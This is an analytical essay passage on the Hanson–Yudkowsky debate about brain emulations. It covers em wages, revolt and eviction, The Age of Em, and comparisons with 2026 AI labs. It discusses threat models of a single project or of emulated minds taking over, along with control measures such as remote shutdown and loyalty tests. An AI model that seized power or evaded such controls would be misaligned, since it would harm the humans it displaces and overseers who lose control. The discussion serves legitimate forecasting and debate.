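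Yudkowsky did not believe in this scenario, because he expected someone to build a dangerous AI first. He used it to argue that races get less stable as competitors make more of their own inputs. A laboratory with a better battery normally has to wait for factories and suppliers, which gives rivals time to catch up. A group with its own nanotechnology and em researchers can immediately use each improvement to make the next. He added that a short lead would give no special advantage if the first ems arrived while computers were still slow and ran at a hundredth of human speed. Miller's first em would be slow in this way.

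Hanson answered the same day with "Dreams of Autarky", extracts from an essay he had written in 1999. He argued that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient factories, colonies and research teams, although progress in each part of the modern economy depends on progress everywhere else. In the comments he agreed that production would become more automated, but said different groups could automate different parts of it and trade with each other.

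Two days later, in "Total Tech Wars", Hanson discussed the expectation of conflict. He argued that every new technology helps some people more than others, so people can treat any new technology as a war, and that a total war exists once a substantial group believes it does. He thought it far better for em firms to seek profits and come to depend on each other, and he asked why ems should be more warlike than other cost-cutting technologies.

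In the same post, Hanson says that if scanning and brain models are ready well before computers are cheap, ems will displace workers gradually as computing costs fall. His most important concession is that if one group suddenly makes the last modelling breakthrough when computers already cost far less than human wages, it "could gain enormous wealth, to use as they saw fit". A group that believed itself at war might use this wealth to gain an overwhelming military advantage. Modelling could plausibly come last, since Hanson thought neuron models might, and the fly emulation of 2026 still cannot learn.

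Yudkowsky objected that "winner-take-all" describes the technology, not anyone's attitude. If progress is smooth enough, he argued, nobody dominates even when rivals keep their work secret. If it is somewhat steeper, one party dominates when rivals keep secrets but not when they share. If it contains cliffs, a single discovery can leave one party able to take over even after everyone has shared everything. Fear of a war can cause one only in the second case. He thought nanotechnology probably fit that case and that AI had cliffs. Hanson said he had yet to hear an argument for why AI would be so far outside previous experience.

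In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky added that a group able to become a singleton might choose not to, or might use the power well. He was more afraid of a future with no singleton, in which rivals waste their resources on attack and defence. Even if no mind could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would want uploads to set up a common constitutional system under majority control. Hanson agreed that a singleton was not obviously bad, but feared that creating one might take a war. He also warned that projects which announce plans to take over the world could provoke serious conflict, especially if they are wrong to think they can do it.

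Miller suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were describing different periods. In his reading, Hanson was claiming that no group would dominate after the first ems, while Yudkowsky was claiming that after an intelligence explosion, one group would dominate or total war would be likely. Both could be right if the gap between the two events is long. Shulman had already given a reason to expect a short gap. A million em researchers running at a thousand times human speed would do more than 80 million years of work in a month, and they could study working emulations while trying to build a better AI.

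### What AI companies show so far

There is no emulation project to test these arguments on. AI companies are an imperfect substitute, but they sell mental work and use their own products for research.

Leading AI companies have short leads. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares models that anyone can download with the best closed models on public sale. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about 4.4 months, which means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI pulled ahead after a speed-up in 2024 and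 Anthropic overtook it after a similar one in late 2025. This supports Hanson, although Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Rivals can also copy a closed model's skills by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Selling only a service therefore protects a secret less well than Yudkowsky and Shulman supposed. This supports Hanson's side, but less strongly in the case of ems, because a song written by an em would reveal almost nothing about how to emulate a brain.

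Shulman could cite evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The exact share is doubtful because Claude rated the work itself, but a leading firm's product is clearly doing much of the research on its successor.

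It is harder to tell whether this is speeding up progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine how badly OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining. Since early 2026 this error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. If AIs doing research are the cause, Shulman's feedback loop has begun. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI fixed a long-standing problem, applied two years of human research at once and used much more computing power. Either way, a three-month lag now represents more progress than it used to.

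The companies are not acting as if they were in a total war. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published these figures even though they help competitors, because he considered shared safety measures urgent. Pachocki proposed common limits that each company would cross only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's data and discussed the proposal's drawbacks. Hanson had hoped for this sort of restraint between rivals. But Kaplan wants limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, a danger Yudkowsky took much more seriously than Hanson did.

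A short lead could also matter more for ems than for today's AI. An AI company whose model is three months behind still has a useful product and can use it for research, but an em project three months behind might have only a nearly finished emulation, with nothing to sell and no em engineers. In those three months, the leader's million ems would do 250,000 researcher-years of work, 25 times what it took to create them.

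## What society would follow, and how did The Age of Em describe it?

If no project takes over, many firms end up competing to sell ems. Hanson had worked out the effect on wages in his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First", fourteen years before the debate.

### How a few willing copies lower everyone's pay

Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with none of them. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether it could earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and start in debt.

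The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one lowers lawyers' pay slightly, and she keeps agreeing until pay reaches her minimum. Suppose lawyers earn $150,000 a year, most lawyer ems refuse to make copies who would earn less than $100,000, and she is content with $30,000. When pay falls to $100,000, the others stop copying themselves, but she continues until it is close to $30,000. There are then more lawyers than before, many of them copies of her, and those who wanted more money have lost their work. Hanson's argument requires only a few ems like her in each trade, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep pay up.

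Investors would speed this up by lending to the capable people most willing to work for little, since their copies are the most likely to repay. Hanson expects that after many rounds of copying, most ems will value life even when it is hard or short. They might see the end of a recent copy as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. He doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible, because ems who copy themselves recklessly lose money in the long run. He also expects ems to take over some trades later than others. A million copies of one person may lack the variety of thought that creative work needs, and janitors should keep their jobs longer than programmers because early ems would lack good bodies.

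Humans would lose most of their wages too, but total wealth would rise. Hanson argues that most humans would come out ahead if they held varied assets, including shares in firms that lend to ems, and if much of ems' wages went to repaying those loans. If the economy doubled every month, $10,000 that grew as fast as the economy would become about $41 million in a year. But most people's main asset is their ability to work, which would lose its value. Hanson advises readers to diversify beforehand, or to save more if they can't.

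The bioethicist James Hughes called this scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". In an email exchange, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), he argued for a guaranteed basic income and for regulation to slow the change. Hanson replied that he was mainly forecasting. He thought the only way to keep em wages far above the cost of making an em was to stop most ems from ever existing, which would require population controls far harsher than China's. He also asked who would count as poor. Each copy of a much-copied em earns very little, though all the copies together may be rich, and an unemployed human may have a far larger income than any one of them. A tax on ems to support humans would therefore mostly transfer money from poorer people to richer ones.

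### Would ems put up with it?

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson wrote that ems might be illegal workers, legal slaves, free minds who rent their bodies and face eviction if they can't pay, or free minds in debt who face repossession. He preferred free ems who rent or borrow, but thought his conclusions didn't depend much on which arrangement was more common.

Yudkowsky thought it historically unrealistic to expect ems to tolerate human owners for more than a week, since they would have all the usual human drives and be faster and far more numerous than humans. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky simply couldn't imagine great inequality without the poor immediately exterminating the rich. Shulman answered that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved robbing and murdering a minority that was richer than its neighbours. He added that the ems wouldn't have to kill anyone on purpose.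 If they merely shared wealth equally, humans would have too little income to live on, because a human costs much more to keep alive than an em.

Hanson gave his main answer to this in a 1994 essay. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they don't, because they have tall friends and would worry that blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommended letting ems live, work, borrow and lend among humans. The advice is sensible but gets harder to follow as ems get faster. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a human's one-minute answer as a wait of almost 17 hours.

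Shulman's second guest post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", is about the workers rather than the owners. He imagines a Google server farm running millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all trained in a programming language that is then replaced by a better one. Retraining every Alice would be wasteful because an investor can pay to train one em and then copy it. Google can now rent copies of Bob, who knows the new language and costs less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and millions of them are about to die. They might turn to politics or violence, and other ems who expect the same fate might join them.

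Shulman sees a dilemma here. If ems won't accept eviction, they will probably seize the owners' wealth, including that of humans. If somebody can make ems so obedient that whole families of copies go quietly to their deaths, somebody can also use obedient ems to create a singleton. Either way, humans don't live peacefully on their investments under competing firms and governments.

Hanson replied the next day in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He argued that ordinary people in poor cultures have accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people, and that most of these cultures weren't totalitarian. He also expected lenders to foresee the danger. Where ems were free, lenders might have to promise them a retirement, perhaps endless life in a cheap, slow virtual world. Lenders could introduce Bobs gradually, house Alices apart if they would become obsolete at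 the same time, and train some Alices in other skills so that the family survived. They could also fit bodies with devices to track and disable them, choose ems who hadn't revolted in simulated tests, or let other copies of Alice own the hardware and make the decision. Hanson didn't know which measure would work best but was willing to bet that something would work.

Shulman had considered some of these methods and agreed that they could work, but his point was that they are powerful means of control. He asked what probability Hanson would give to a secret government project with a six-month lead using them to set up a singleton. Competition between states had stopped anyone from imposing a global policy against more efficient ways of living, but a state with the first ems might be able to do so. Hanson answered that repossessing bodies and checking work histories, as people already do with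 cars and job applicants, came nowhere near producing a totalitarian world. Shulman said he had a detailed model of how it could happen but would need several posts to explain it.

Hanson resolves part of the dilemma. Retirement is his best answer because it removes the motive for revolt without requiring obedience. If the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, a million retired Alices slowed down a thousandfold cost no more than a thousand working ones. Retirement also wouldn't help anyone conquer the world. But Hanson writes in the same post that cultures able to avoid such guarantees would have a substantial competitive advantage, and his case for low wages assumes that competition removes avoidable costs. The remaining methods include loyalty tests and remote shutdown, which a government could use on em soldiers as easily as a firm could on programmers. These methods would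 make a singleton easier to build, though not likely by themselves.

His historical cases also fit the later ems better than the first ones. The first ems would remember growing up in rich societies and would have what Hanson calls "luxurious attitudes" to death, so investors would have to find the few who didn't share them.

### From the blog post to the book

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that ems are cheap and tries to work out the rest of their world. He assumes that engineers can copy ems and run them at different speeds, but can alter em minds only through a limited set of tweaks. He also assumes that markets are mostly competitive and lightly regulated, and that other AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. That last assumption looks wrong in 2026.

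| | 1994 essay | 2008 post | 2016 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Wages, values and politics | Whether one project could take over | Everyday life and institutions among ems |
| Doubling time | No figure | No figure, but a week to a month in Hanson's essay that June | One month |
| Typical em speed | No figure, though one example runs at 260 times human speed | No figure | 1,000 times human speed |
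| Who gets copied | Perhaps a few dozen people, billions of times | Sane people with well-paid skills | About 1,000 people, whose copies earn most wages |
| Length of the era | Long, at least as ems experience it | Perhaps a few years before the next change | A year or two |
| Humans | Can get richer if they own varied assets | Owners of ems dominate the economy with them | Live like retirees on their investments |

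The Age of Em keeps the 1994 wage argument and makes it more precise. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand scanned people compete for jobs. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. Most work goes to "spurs", copies that clan members make for a single working day and that end or retire afterward. This changes the eviction problem because most ems who end have lived apart from the original for only a few hours, and Hanson expects ems to think of ending this way as forgetting rather than death. Longer-lived ems lose their mental flexibility within a few subjective centuries and retire to slow hardware.

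Much of the detail follows from how fast ems run. An em running 1,000 times as fast as a human notices delays 1,000 times as short, so two such ems can talk comfortably in virtual reality only within about 15 kilometres of each other. At that distance a signal makes the round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which feels to them like a tenth of a second. Hanson therefore expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the volume. An era of a year or two would feel to them like one or two thousand years.

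In The Age of Em, Hanson says much less than he did in 2008 about how this world would arrive, covering the start of the em economy in a few short sections. He still expects a sudden, narrow change if models of brain cells are the last technology needed to arrive, so he recommends speeding up research on them. In 2008 he listed faster minds among the reasons for growth, but in the book he writes that speed alone should add little. That makes sense if one em at 1,000 times human speed costs as much as a thousand ems at human speed.

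The economist Bryan Caplan, in a review on Econlib (2016), called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". One of Hanson's arguments for it is that a 3D printer can print about half its own parts in three days, so it could copy itself in about five weeks even if the other half took ten times as long. Caplan replied that zoning rules, scarce resources and any job that ems did badly would hold the economy back. Hanson said people could have raised the same objections before farming and industry. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan replied that an economy that keeps doubling monthly must overcome new bottlenecks faster and faster. Caplan's argument is stronger, because printers that copy themselves do not supply the other things an economy needs, such as power stations.

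Hanson criticizes the idea of a local takeoff more harshly in the book than in the debate. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which he compares it to a "super-villain comic book plot" and gives fifteen reasons to doubt it. He argues, for example, that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research, that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress. Muehlhauser considered Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, but agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites often support his claims less strongly than he suggests.

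### Would the ems still be like people?

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap, suspected in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that people would mostly argue about whether emulation was feasible. But critics who accepted the premise also found plenty to dispute in the book.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander liked the book very much. In *Book Review: Age of Em*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, he objected that a local takeoff was no stranger than civilisation passing from humans to ems in a year or two. He worried mainly that Hanson had made the ems too human. If firms can tweak minds, he argued, they will give every worker a permanent dose of something like a stimulant, without the bodily side effects. They could also give bosses control of their workers' reward centres. The ems would then want to think only about their current task, and Alexander saw little difference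 between that and an economy of machines trading with each other for no one's benefit.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human traits are. He argued that breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and workers who neglect office politics lose out to those who don't. He pointed out that Alexander had a demanding job and still wrote long essays, and doubted that drugs to suppress distraction would make him more productive overall. This answer is strong for the early em era, which is all Hanson claims, but it may be weaker later because there would be a thousand subjective years to look for better tweaks and exact copies to test them on.

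Caplan thought selection would have the same effect without any tweaks. He expected firms to copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with almost no personal life. In a later Econlib post, he estimated that at least 90% of the book's details would then be wrong. Caplan reports in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, that Hanson maintained most of his predictions would still hold. The forecasts about wages, hardware and cities should hold even if Caplan is right about selection, because they don't depend on ems' personalities. The chapters on love, religion and friendship would be much more likely to be wrong.

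They also disagreed about slavery. Hanson argued that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves, and that threats of pain motivate only routine physical work. Caplan replied that the research behind this covers workers who can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard and well in fear of execution. He added that owners can set harsh but achievable targets when they know exactly what a worker can do. Owners of ems would know this unusually well because they could watch other copies do the same job.

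### What happens to the humans?

Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of the em world. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the laws and markets that everyone relies on. Ems would also have their own slow retirees to protect. Caplan replied that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and ems live through millennia in one human year, the chance per year is about 40%. His figure requires about 100 generations a year. At the book's typical speed, with 25 years to a generation, a year has 40 generations and the chance is 18%, or 33% over two years. That is still an alarming risk for people with no other income. Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, but he didn't dispute the numbers.

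Caplan expected docile ems who would pose no serious threat to humanity. But docile ems would also serve whoever wanted to rule everyone else, which is the other half of Shulman's dilemma.

In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, published in *Futures*, Baum (2017) praised the book as by far the most detailed account of an em world but found Hanson "overly optimistic" about humans. Hanson writes that humans who own no part of the em economy are likely to starve, and Baum expected even the owners to lose their wealth to ems through trickery or threats. In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that clever people have never taken everything from the less clever, and that wealth and intelligence are only weakly correlated. That is true among humans, but ems could think a thousand times as fast as humans and copy themselves.

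The philosopher Steve Fuller compared humans' position to that of animals, whose needs people find hard to understand and often neglect. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that people identify more with their ancestors than with their descendants, so ems should feel closer to humans than humans feel to ems. He conceded that with enough change ems could come to see humans much as humans see animals. He thought humans should worry most that the age of em might last only a year or two and be followed by an even faster era, about which he could say very little.
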